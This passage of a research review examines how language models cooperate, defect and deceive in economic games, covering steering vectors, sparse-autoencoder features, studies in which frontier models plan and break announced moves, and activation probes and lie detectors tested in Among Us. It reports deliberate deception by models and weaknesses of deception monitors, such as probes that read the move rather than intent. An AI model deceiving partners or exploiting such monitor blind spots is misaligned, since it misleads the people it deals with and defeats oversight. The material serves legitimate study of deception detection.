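The paper's account of where the override is located also had to change. In the May version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reported that switching off the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves had an effect of exactly 0.000 in every condition, and they concluded that the override is not located in any particular head. For the October revision, they discovered that their code had never switched off the heads, so the reported values were copies of the baseline. They then rebuilt the experiment with a check that disabling a whole layer changes the answer.

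All of these interventions used the 8B model, which defects in actual play. The override is meant to explain why other models always cooperate, but the evidence from those models comes from logit lens readings, without causal tests.

### Changing the names of the moves

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The late surge and the larger models' fixed cooperation both disappeared. The payoffs stayed the same, so much of the apparent willingness to cooperate was a response to the word "Cooperate". The exception was Qwen-72B, which still cooperated in every round when it always chose its top-scoring answer.

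*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model cooperated in every round, whether it kept the same partner or met new ones. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. The model's constant cooperation may not count against the previous result, because the cooperative move was apparently labelled B for the models, and a preference for that letter would produce the same choices. Letter preferences of this kind turned up in the matrix games.

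Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs. They labeled the moves Circle and Square at random, and the prompts gave no equilibrium or familiar name. Six of the games have exactly the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the two players' payoffs differ. In one of them, each player earns more by playing Square whatever the other does, but they earn 5 and 6 if both play Square and 6 and 7 if both play Circle.

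The first row below gives the distance from equilibrium in the original Prisoner's Dilemma with one-word answers. The other rows are averages of the paper's results for individual random games.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **6 unnamed dilemmas** | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| **6 unnamed games with dominant moves but no dilemma** | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
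| **12 unnamed games that require mixing moves** | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The larger models came much closer to equilibrium in the unnamed dilemmas. Qwen-72B's average of 0.24 corresponds to cooperating in about 12% of rounds, if both copies cooperate equally often. The 8B model moved away from equilibrium. It had hardly ever cooperated in the named game but made the cooperative move about 95% of the time in the Square and Circle example above. That could reflect the small gain from defecting, or a bias toward the word "Circle".

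Wording doesn't fully explain the models' choices, however. With neutral labels in both groups, all four models were further from equilibrium in the six dilemmas than in the six games where the players also had dominant moves but lost nothing when both played them. The prospect of mutual gain therefore seems to pull the models somewhat toward cooperation, although six games is a small sample and the 8B model's results vary widely across them.

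That pull may be reasonable. The prompt tells each model to maximise its total payoff "over many rounds" and doesn't specify a final round. Cooperation can be the best reply in such a game, as the grim trigger calculations showed. The paper measures distance from the Nash equilibrium of a single round, so it counts sensible long-run cooperation as a failure.

### Mixed pairs and written reasoning

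When two different large models played the named Prisoner's Dilemma with one-word answers, they cooperated in all 50 rounds, just as each did with its own copy. Pairing any of them with the 8B model ended cooperation almost at once. Each of these mixed pairs finished at a distance of 0.063. With 50 rounds, that figure arises if one player cooperates once and the other twice:

√(2 × (0.02² + 0.04²)) = 0.063

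Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the 8B model defected 98% of the time, which means it cooperated in one of the 50 rounds. Its partner must then have cooperated twice and defected 48 times. The larger models therefore cooperated only as long as their partner did, as tit for tat and grim trigger do. An override that simply forced the word "Cooperate" would not have stopped working so quickly.

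The May version presented this collapse as surprising because, in its data, the 8B model mostly cooperated with copies of itself. In the revision's 15 runs of that pairing, the model defected almost constantly. The 8B model therefore defects habitually in this game, and its partners respond to that.

The larger models also stopped cooperating when they reasoned in writing. Llama-70B defected in every round against its copy when it reasoned step by step before answering. When the models could reason privately, the results varied widely from run to run. Qwen-32B's distance averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.94, so most runs must have ended near one extreme or the other. Small differences early in a game apparently decided whether a pair settled into cooperation or defection.

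In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, the models' final internal readouts match how the models play when they answer in one word. The paper claims that the readouts match play with step-by-step reasoning, but its own results contradict this. Llama-70B's final readout gives cooperation a probability of 0.821, and the model always cooperates in the one-word games. With step-by-step reasoning, its distance from Nash play is 0.00, which means that both copies defect throughout (full cooperation would be 2.00). The 8B model's readout gives cooperation a probability of 0.393, and that model nearly always defects in the one-word games. The readouts match the one-word games, as one would expect, because they are taken at the point where the model must answer without having reasoned.

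Unconditional cooperation seems to be limited mainly to older models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a standard single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When given a similarity score for the two players, six of the nine models tested always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change between 60% and 80%. This evidence is purely behavioural, but it suggests that a constant push toward cooperation would describe current models poorly.

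### Persona vectors

A direction that separates "Cooperate" from "Defect" is tied to a single game. A **persona vector** is a more general direction that represents a character trait, such as altruism or forgiveness, and researchers build it from ordinary prose. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built several for Qwen 2.5-7B and tested whether they change how the model plays.

For altruism, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions to put others first and five to put itself first. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer. The persona vector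 x is the mean difference between these averages for the altruistic and selfish answers, and the researchers steered Qwen by adding β times x at layer 20 of 28.

In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering at β = 3. This steering also made it cooperate more often in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. None of the training dilemmas was a game, so the vector's effect carries over from moral advice to decisions about money. In the model's explanations, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and 0.02 times at β = 3, while "kind" never appeared at β = −3 and appeared about once per answer at β = 3.

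Steering the model away from altruism worked poorly. As β decreased to −2, the model became slightly more selfish, but at lower values its offers in the Dictator Game and in a bargaining game rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction in activation space rather than being the opposite of altruism. Their measurements without steering are consistent with this, since the model's answers under selfish instructions were much like its answers under no instructions.

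The May version of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gives a different explanation, in which a push toward altruism strengthens a cooperative mechanism that is already active and a push away has to overcome it. Their steering results in the 8B model don't fit this, because defection was easier to induce than cooperation. A push of strength 5 toward defection took the probability of defection to 99.5%, while a push of strength 10 toward cooperation took the probability of cooperation to only 82%.

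The gap between what a steered model writes and what it does matters more for betrayal. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector and tested it in eight situations, such as dealing with a partner who had kept everything in an earlier round. GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered answers as more forgiving in every game, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving in several of them. In the Trust Game, a player sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. After a betrayal, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and dwell on what it could gain by investing. The gap was milder when the model had to compensate someone who had lost $100 because of it. Strong altruism steering tripled the altruism ratings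 but raised the payment by only half.

This result shows that steering with a single vector can change what a model says and what it does by different amounts, or in opposite directions. A monitor that read only the explanations would have judged the steered model more trusting when it was risking less money. This is not deception, because nothing indicates that the model represents its forgiving words as false, and a careful first payment is a reasonable way to restore trust. The ratings also have a weakness, because the model that judged the results had selected the answers used to make the vectors.

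Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects other people to do. They rewrote the games so that Qwen had to predict, for example, how much the other player would give. Steering along the expectation vector shifted these predictions more, and more consistently in the intended direction, than steering along the model's own altruism vector. The two vectors overlap only partly. A player who plans to exploit a partner needs this separation, because it must expect cooperation without intending to cooperate. However, the test measured only the model's predictions, not its own moves.

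### Sparse autoencoders

Persona vectors require researchers to decide in advance which trait to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** starts from the activations and learns a long list of directions that describe them. It is a small, separate network with two steps, an encoder and a decoder, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes as follows:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here x is the model's activation vector, and σ is a simple function that sets some of the results to zero. The vector z is much longer than x, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes non-zero entries in z, so only a few entries are active for any given token. Each entry is a *feature*, and the matching row of W₂ is its direction in the model's activation space. Adding that row to the residual stream steers the model with the feature.

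The features come without names, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. The resulting name is a hypothesis. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports that, for Llama-3.3-70B, the company Goodfire had Claude interpret the features and kept 65,536 of them. The list may be incomplete, so a missing "betrayal" feature would not prove that the model lacks the concept.

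*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) applied the method to a short repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly with Gemma-2B. The prompt describes two investment projects. If both partners choose "project green", each earns $5, and if both choose "project blue", each earns $3. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing, so choosing blue is defection.

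A preliminary experiment had shown why the game history needs to be controlled. The larger model Mixtral 8x7B played games of up to 50 rounds, with very little randomness in its sampling, against an opponent that always cooperated. From an identical prompt, it defected about 20% of the time in some games and about 80% in others. For Gemma, Chojnacki therefore fixed the first three rounds and measured the probability of "blue" in round four. Each round has four possible outcomes, so this probability was averaged over all 64 possible histories.

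Gemma's autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 2,339 were active somewhere in the prompt. Chojnacki added and subtracted each active feature and recorded the effect on defection. The unsteered model defected with a probability of 55%. The results for some notable features were as follows.

| Feature | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| **Sacrifice** | 22% | 69% |
| **Green** | 23% | 95% |
| **Blue** | 80% | 4% |
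| **Trust** | 50% | 47% |

The "sacrifice" feature moves defection by 47 percentage points between its two settings, a large effect for a single direction. The features for the colour words move it by 72 and 76 points, while the feature for trust has almost no effect. Chojnacki treats the colours as a sanity check, since a push toward the word "green" should produce more "green". The colour results also show that a feature can control the move without being related to cooperation.

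That possibility is hard to exclude for the other features, because green always meant cooperation. Chojnacki was surprised that a feature for "environment" strongly affected the choice in both Gemma 2 and Llama-3. Subtracting it from Llama-3-8B raised defection from about 70% to 95%. The feature may have this effect because "green" is also the ordinary word for environmentally friendly investment. Swapping the colours would have settled this. The "sacrifice" feature also responds to text about hope, victims and opposition to violence, and its effect doesn't rise steadily with the strength of steering. With more than two thousand features to choose from, at least one of the strongest would probably have a fitting name by chance.

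The paper's main result comes from a different feature, "good faith/bad faith" in Llama-3-8B, which lowers defection by 28 points according to the abstract. That figure is the difference between the defection rates in the two steered settings, 47% and 75%. The unsteered model defects 70% of the time, so the reduction from that baseline is 23 points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether adding or subtracting the feature lowers defection. The results section reports the 47% rate for adding it, while the appendix reports the same rate for subtracting it.

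*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that such features can reflect more than a label. The study had Llama-3.1-8B play the Dictator Game under two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and selected 2,048 candidate features that consistently distinguished the prompts even when the wording and amounts changed. Copying the values of some of these features from the selfish prompt into the generous one reduced giving. The effect was largest for features that were more active on reasoning problems than on quick judgements. Copying these lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equal number of randomly chosen unclassified candidates. Features linked to words of strategy, such as "zero" and "split", had a substantial effect, while those linked to emotional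 words, such as "hate" and "fun", had very little.

The researchers then combined the useful features into one steering vector and applied it to other games under a neutral prompt. In the Trust Game, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the money to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. So steering toward selfishness can work, at least in this model and with this method. The same vector barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it does not simply make numbers larger or smaller.

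The steering direction may not represent altruism. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Positive steering made the model offer more as proposer but also demand more as responder, whereas a purely generous responder would accept less. Both results fit better with an idea of equal division, which features that promote "split" and "equal" would provide.

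### Defection or the word for it

If a model represents defection, meaning gain at a partner's expense, then pushing it along that representation should favour whichever move has those payoffs, whatever the move is called, whereas a reaction to a word should depend on the word. The late surge in Llama-3-8B behaved like a reaction to a word, because it disappeared when the word "Cooperate" did. The strongest Gemma features named in the study were for the colours of the moves. In Qwen 2.5-7B, forgiving language increased while forgiving choices decreased.

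Yet some effects carry over too well for words alone to explain them. Sun and Zhang took their vector from moral dilemmas, and it changed choices about sums of money. A vector Zhang and colleagues took from one game shifted choices in several others. Even in unnamed games, the models Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested leaned toward moves that benefit both players. These results all involve generosity or fair shares, and the evidence that models represent these is considerably stronger than the evidence that they represent defection.

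The difference matters because a model can lack generosity without being treacherous. Reducing generosity makes a player keep more of the money in every game, whereas a treacherous player has to cooperate in most rounds and defect in a well-chosen one. A sharper test would extract a direction from games in which Circle is the selfish move, then clamp it in games in which Square is the selfish move. The direction would be tracking the payoffs if the model switched to Square, or the word if it stayed with Circle.

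## Whether a planned broken promise shows in the activations

A player who plans to break a promise has to distinguish the move it intends from the move it announces. Frontier models readily write down plans to break promises when an experiment gives them a place to do so, but this is evidence only about their behaviour. Finding the plan in a model's activations is harder. A seemingly perfect result from Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, probably shows only that the activations contain the move the model is about to make.

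### Planning one move and announcing another

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) split each round of a game into three stages. Five players wrote private plans, then announced their moves one after another, then chose their actual moves after seeing all the announcements, which were not binding. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 each played six games of ten rounds, at first only against copies of themselves.

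One game is the Diner's Dilemma, in effect a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra $6, so they end up $3.80 better off whatever the others order. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each diner nets $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

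The paper counts a broken announcement as premeditated if the announcement already contradicted the private plan:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that contradicted the plan / all broken announcements

The table shows how often each model broke its announcements, with the premeditation rate in brackets. The figures come from *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes the same experiment.

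| | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 96.7% (99.9%) | 98.4% (99.8%) | 26.7% (98.1%) |
| **El Farol Bar** (going out pays only if under half go) | 49.3% (32.3%) | 98.6% (100%) | 36.6% (73.8%) |
| **Public Goods** (a shared pool rewards free riders) | 25.5% (92.2%) | 87.6% (94.6%) | 19.8% (91.9%) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** (overfishing empties the lake) | 74.2% (54.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) | 53.8% (89.2%) |
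| **Volunteer's Dilemma** (one must pay or all lose) | 29.2% (4.5%) | 65.7% (87.0%) | 61.9% (44.4%) |
| **Weakest Link** (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15.3% (75.8%) | 25.0% (75.2%) | 0.0% |

In the four cases with the most broken announcements, the models had already planned over 90% of the breaks. The rate varies a lot in the other cases. GPT-5.2, for example, planned hardly any of its broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi attributes this to the model sincerely offering to volunteer, then backing out after seeing that others had offered too.

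A model can also break an announcement without betraying anyone. Llama broke nearly all of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned an average of 2.99 per player, almost the full cooperative payoff of 3, so these planned falsehoods harmed nobody. GPT-5.2 broke about as many and earned exactly 2, because all five copies ordered the expensive dish.

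In mixed groups, some models did exploit others. When others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, while GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, about 90% of their announcements were false in the first round. Both ordered the expensive dish throughout, so they kept defecting, but by the fourth round they announced it truthfully.

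The experiment also encourages the plans it measures. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will say, which suggests that the answers may differ. Later prompts include the model's plan, so a model that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" only has to follow it. Shi and colleagues accordingly describe the premeditation as self-reported. The results show that frontier models can form a deceptive plan and carry it out, but are weaker evidence of how often they would do so without a planning stage.

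### Broken promises without a planning stage

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine models in single-round versions of the same games, with no planning stage. The prompt included an announcement attributed to the model, and the models departed from it in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 rated the models' explanations for 20,428 such departures. For most models, the majority of explanations did not acknowledge breaking the announcement. This is only modest evidence that the models were unaware of breaking it, because they had not chosen the announcement and the prompt asked for brief reasoning.

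If unsolicited deception is strategic, models should mislead others more often when they gain from it. Earlier experiments tested this in two-player, two-move games, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* summarises previous work as showing that models misstate their intended moves when this is useful. Its own results show a similar sensitivity to payoffs. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, 38.4% when their gain would hurt the group, and 19.3% when doing so benefited neither them nor the group. However, because the announcements were assigned, these results only show whether a model does what it announced, not whether it would choose an announcement to mislead others.

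Deception took a different form when models could talk freely or stay silent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, placed four copies of GPT-5.4 in a small simulated world, where they gathered food and water for a shared settlement. Each agent saw only what happened in its own region. The agents still wrote private plans but did not have to announce anything, and the prompts never mentioned deception. In one condition every agent aimed to keep the settlement alive, in another every agent aimed to end with the most resources, and a third mixed the goals.

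Rules checked each message against what its sender had personally seen, and a language model judged whether the sender's private plan already contained the deception. An agent-round is one agent's turn in one round.

| | All cooperative | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Messages labelled deceptive** | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| **Agent-rounds with planned deception** | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
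| **Share of those without a deceptive message** | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

Competitive agents mostly planned to withhold information. The remaining planned cases, in which an agent also sent a deceptive message, made up about 1.8%, 1.5% and 1.8% of all agent-rounds in the three conditions. Competition therefore greatly increased planned silence but barely changed the share of rounds with planned lies, although competitive agents sent only about half as many messages as cooperative ones.

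The labels cover more than deception in the sense used here. The rules count a message as fabricated if it describes a region its sender never visited, even if the sender was passing on another agent's true report. This probably inflates the figure for cooperative agents, who talked the most. Planned silence also counts as deception, although silence need not lead anyone to believe something false. Even so, a probe trained only on broken promises would have little to detect in most of the rounds where competitive agents planned to keep others uninformed.

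### Gemma's promises in a noisy Prisoner's Dilemma

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, looked for signs of a planned broken promise in a model's activations. They had copies of Gemma-3-12B play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt mentioned only a 70% chance that another round would follow. In each round the model reasoned in writing, declared a move and wrote a one-sentence message to its opponent. A program then flipped the declared move with 10% probability, so a player who saw a defection could not tell whether it was intended.

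Each copy had one of three personas. The neutral persona had no instruction beyond playing the game, the benevolent one cared equally about both players' payoffs, and the deceptive one cared more about its own. The paper describes the deceptive persona as instructed to deceive, but the prompt only allows it to "consider how to mislead or deceive your opponent" if this serves its interest.

The deceptive persona broke 84% of its promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for the neutral persona and none for the benevolent one. Messages from the neutral and benevolent personas carried about 0.5 bits of information about the sender's next move, where 1 bit would be enough to predict a choice between two equally likely moves. The deceptive persona's messages carried 0.02 bits, so an opponent could learn almost nothing from them about its next move.

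Opponents soon stopped cooperating with the deceptive persona, and lying did not benefit it. Against a neutral partner, it earned an average of 1.69 per round, while the neutral and benevolent personas earned 2.33 and 2.34. It also did worst against the other two types of partner. Its play resembled constant defection, so these games contain little of the trust-building that precedes a betrayal in a long game such as Diplomacy.

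Lying was much more profitable in a four-player game where players either harvested shared apples or cleaned up the pollution that reduced the supply. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round when the players could exchange messages and 3.76 when they could not. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent players had no good way to punish a cheat because they could not exclude it from the apples. The paper reports probe results only for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where deception was unprofitable.

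Tirapongprasert and colleagues limited the probe to rounds in which the deceptive persona promised cooperation and the executed move was defection. The model had chosen to defect in most of these rounds, but in the rest it had chosen to cooperate and the program had flipped its move. The persona, the kind of promise and the visible outcome are the same in both groups, so the probe cannot use them to tell the groups apart. The researchers recorded activations at layer 32 of 48, at the token where the model declared its move, and compared the probe with classifiers that used only text.

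| What the classifier read | AUC for intended and accidental betrayals |
|---|---|
| **Activations** | 1.00 |
| **Facts from the prompt, such as past moves** | 0.76 |
| **The message** | 0.65 |
| **Words of the private reasoning** | 0.50 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the activations encode deceptive intent that the model's private reasoning does not reveal.

### Reading the move instead of the plan

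The program flips a move only after the model has declared it. The model therefore declared "Cooperate" before an accidental betrayal and "Defect" before an intended one. The probe reads the activations as the model declares its move, so it could score 1.00 just by detecting which word the model was producing, without any information about the promise.

A classifier given the declared word would be the right control, and it would also score 1.00 because that word determines the label. According to the paper, the classifier for prompt facts did receive the agent's "decided action". It scored only 0.76, so this field must have held the move after the flip, which was defection in every case. The gap between 0.76 and 1.00 shows that the model's choice is hard to predict from the situation, but not that the activations contain a plan to deceive.

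Work on other tasks supports the simpler reading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as it worked through multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, a classifier identified that option from the activations 79.4% of the time, but identified the final answer only 30.3% of the time, little better than guessing. The activations mainly revealed what the model was about to write. The paper presents this as a description of its data, not as firm evidence, because one of its control tests failed.

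Probe accuracy also depends on which token is probed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model decided whether to intervene or hold back. When it reasoned first, probes predicted the decision little better than a text-based classifier until near the end of the reasoning, where their AUC rose to 0.976. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same position in the prompt reached an AUC of 0.997 before the model had written anything. Gemma also reasoned before choosing, so a probe should score high at the end of its reasoning for any ordinary decision, honest or not.

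The order of the stages is also a problem. According to the paper, Gemma chose its move before writing that round's message, and the message prompt stated the move it had "already decided" on. The printed decision prompt includes past moves and the opponent's last message, but none of Gemma's own messages. If the experiment followed these prompts, the input up to the probed token contained no promise from Gemma, so Gemma could hardly have represented breaking one. However, the paper's analysis section says that the prompt contained the message, so the exact input is unclear.

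Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidental betrayals. Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that AUC does not depend on how common each class is. This is true of its expected value, but the precision of the estimate still depends on the number of rare cases. Even a probe that classified all 25 correctly might misclassify up to about 11% of such cases in general, since 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05. The uncertainty is greater if several cases came from the same game. The probe's AUC fell to 0.39 when the researchers shuffled the labels, so it was not merely memorising its training data. The small sample makes the result less precise, but it is less of a threat to the basic finding that the two groups differ.

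The small number of examples matters more for the claim about private reasoning. The word-based classifier learns from about 20 accidental cases at a time and scores 0.50, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.65. The prompt asked Gemma to think step by step before choosing, so one would expect its reasoning to give some sign of the move. The classifier may have failed because it had too few examples rather than because Gemma concealed its intention.

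The persona also limits what we can conclude about Gemma's propensity to deceive. Gemma often broke promises when the prompt raised the possibility of deceiving and almost never did otherwise, so the experiment mainly shows that Gemma can play a deceptive character.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would include both honest and deceptive versions of each move.

| | Intends to cooperate | Intends to defect |
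|---|---|---|
| **Announces cooperation** | Honest | Deceptive |
| **Announces defection** | Deceptive | Honest |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used only the top row, where the model announces cooperation and a probe for the move gives the same answers as a probe for deception. With all four cases in equal numbers, a probe that detected only the move, or only the announcement, would have an AUC of 0.5 for deception. A linear probe cannot combine the two facts, because no weighted sum of them separates the matching pairs from the mismatched ones, so if one succeeded, the network would have to be representing the mismatch in some form. The unusual case, announcing defection and then cooperating, does occur in Llama 4 Maverick's play in the Diner's Dilemma.

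Researchers should record the activations while the model writes its promise, before it declares a move. The prompt should not mention deception or tell the model which move it has chosen. In at least some tasks, a model's decision can be read from its activations early on. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that probes could predict whether reasoning models would call an external tool, in some cases before the models had written any reasoning. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* could not detect the final answer early in the model's reasoning on a multiple-choice task. A quarter of the way through, its classifier was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common answer.

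Labelling the examples is also difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that testing a detector requires clear examples of both honesty and deception. A game records whether a player kept a promise, but not whether the player meant to keep it when making it. Two runs with identical text up to the promise have identical activations there, even if the model later keeps the promise in one and breaks it in the other, so the outcome of a single run is a poor label for the model's state when it made the promise.

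Researchers could get around this by continuing the game many times from each promise. If the model breaks its word in 80 of 100 continuations from one promise and in 10 of 100 from another, they can test whether a probe on the activations at the promise predicts that difference better than the text does. This would measure a tendency to betray. If the model had already written a private plan, the researchers would also need to check whether the probe was only detecting what the plan said.

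The names of the moves should vary between games. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did something similar with yes-or-no questions. It randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to the letters A and B, so a probe on the last token before the reasoning began had to detect the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

Gemma's neutral persona would supply few examples, since it broke only 1.1% of its promises. Other open-weight models might supply more. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Llama-3.3-70B departed from 58.9% of its assigned announcements and Qwen3-235B from 56.6%, without being encouraged to deceive. It is unknown whether they would break promises as often if they had written the promises themselves.

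Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest causal tests, such as copying activations between runs, as future work. Esakkiraja and colleagues show that such tests can work on early decisions. Steering changed the decision about the tool in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its written reasoning. In a game with promises, steering along a direction that represents the move should change the model's move but not its promise. Removing a direction that represents the deceptive plan should make the promise and the move match, because the model either keeps its promise or openly announces that it will defect.

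## Lie detectors built on activations, tested in games of hidden roles

Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained their probe for broken promises on the same game in which they tested it, so it could score perfectly just by reading the move. A detector trained on text from outside the game can't take this shortcut. If it still responds when a model lies in a game, the model probably has some general representation of lying. Games of hidden roles, such as Among Us and Werewolf, suit this test because a few players have to mislead the rest to win. Detectors trained on text from outside these games can pick out those players almost perfectly. However, those players also receive different instructions from the rest, so it is hard to tell whether a detector has found the dishonesty or the instructions.

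### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built an early detector of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They paired simple statements of fact with instructions to be honest or deceptive. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces the method, lists several pairs of opposing instructions. One instruction is to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and its counterpart replaces "honest" with "dishonest".

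*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The researchers cut the last five words from each statement, recorded one layer's activations on the last five remaining tokens, and trained a linear probe to tell the two instructions apart. Because the statement breaks off early, the probe has to learn from the model's state before any false ending appears. The detector scores a new response by averaging the probe's output over all the tokens in the response. The researchers aimed to set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of ordinary, honest responses would exceed it.

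Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the detector caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure on role-playing scenarios only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of each response's average. With the mistake corrected, the detector caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUC, but it matters when using the detector to raise alarms, because that requires a threshold.

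Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which answered trivia questions after being told to lie or be honest. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. More capable models' lies were generally easier to detect. Evidence from closed models is scarcer and less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which similar probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

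### Impostors in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the party game *Among Us*. Five crewmates have tasks to finish around a spaceship, while two impostors try to kill them without being identified. On each turn, a model reads its role, its location and what it has observed, then writes a summary, a plan and an action. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone talks for three rounds, then votes on whom to eject.

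The prompts give the rules without any examples of deception, but an impostor can hardly win without misleading others. The paper therefore describes the game as a test of a model's capability to deceive, not its propensity to do so. In 2,054 games among 18 models available in April 2025, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models, but no better at finding impostors.

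For the internal tests, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used Phi-4, an open-weight model with about 15 billion parameters. They trained probes on layer 20 of 40, using several datasets from outside the game, including one that contrasts honest and dishonest instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated each turn for lying (an intentionally false statement) and deception (any statement or action intended to mislead). The probe trained on contrasting instructions had an AUC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUCs stayed above 0.95 when the researchers evaluated only the deceptive statement, without the written plan.

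These scores may reflect the assigned role more than the lie. The paper's sample prompt begins by telling the model that it is an impostor, and it names both impostors. The probe had learned to recognise an instruction to be dishonest, and the impostor role is almost the same instruction. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their deception label is "very correlated" with the role and that their detectors might just respond to words associated with it.

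The difference between the two scores also fits this explanation. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, so the lying label follows the role less closely than the deception label does. The detector scored higher on deception, whereas a detector of false statements should score higher on lying.

Probes trained on correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, without any instruction about honesty, also did well in the game, which is harder to explain by the role alone. However, probes trained on instructed dishonesty failed to pick out the incorrect answers. The researchers suggest that a model reading a wrong answer is not trying to deceive anyone. To test whether the role alone explains the probes' success in the game, one could compare true and false statements from impostors only, since the role would be the same in both groups.

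Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested ten sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.3-70B, measuring how well each one distinguished impostors from crewmates. The table shows five of them.

| Label of the feature | AUC |
|---|---|
| **The assistant should promote and embody honesty** | 0.967 |
| **Acts of deception and dishonesty** | 0.851 |
| **Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior** | 0.675 |
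| **The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties** | 0.500 |
| **Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness** | 0.182 |

An AUC of 0.182 means the feature mostly ranked the two groups in the wrong order, so reversing its sign would give 0.818. The researchers suggest that this feature is active when a text analyses deception, not when the model itself deceives. Steering with the strongest features did not make impostors more honest. Small interventions had no effect, and large ones made the model hallucinate.

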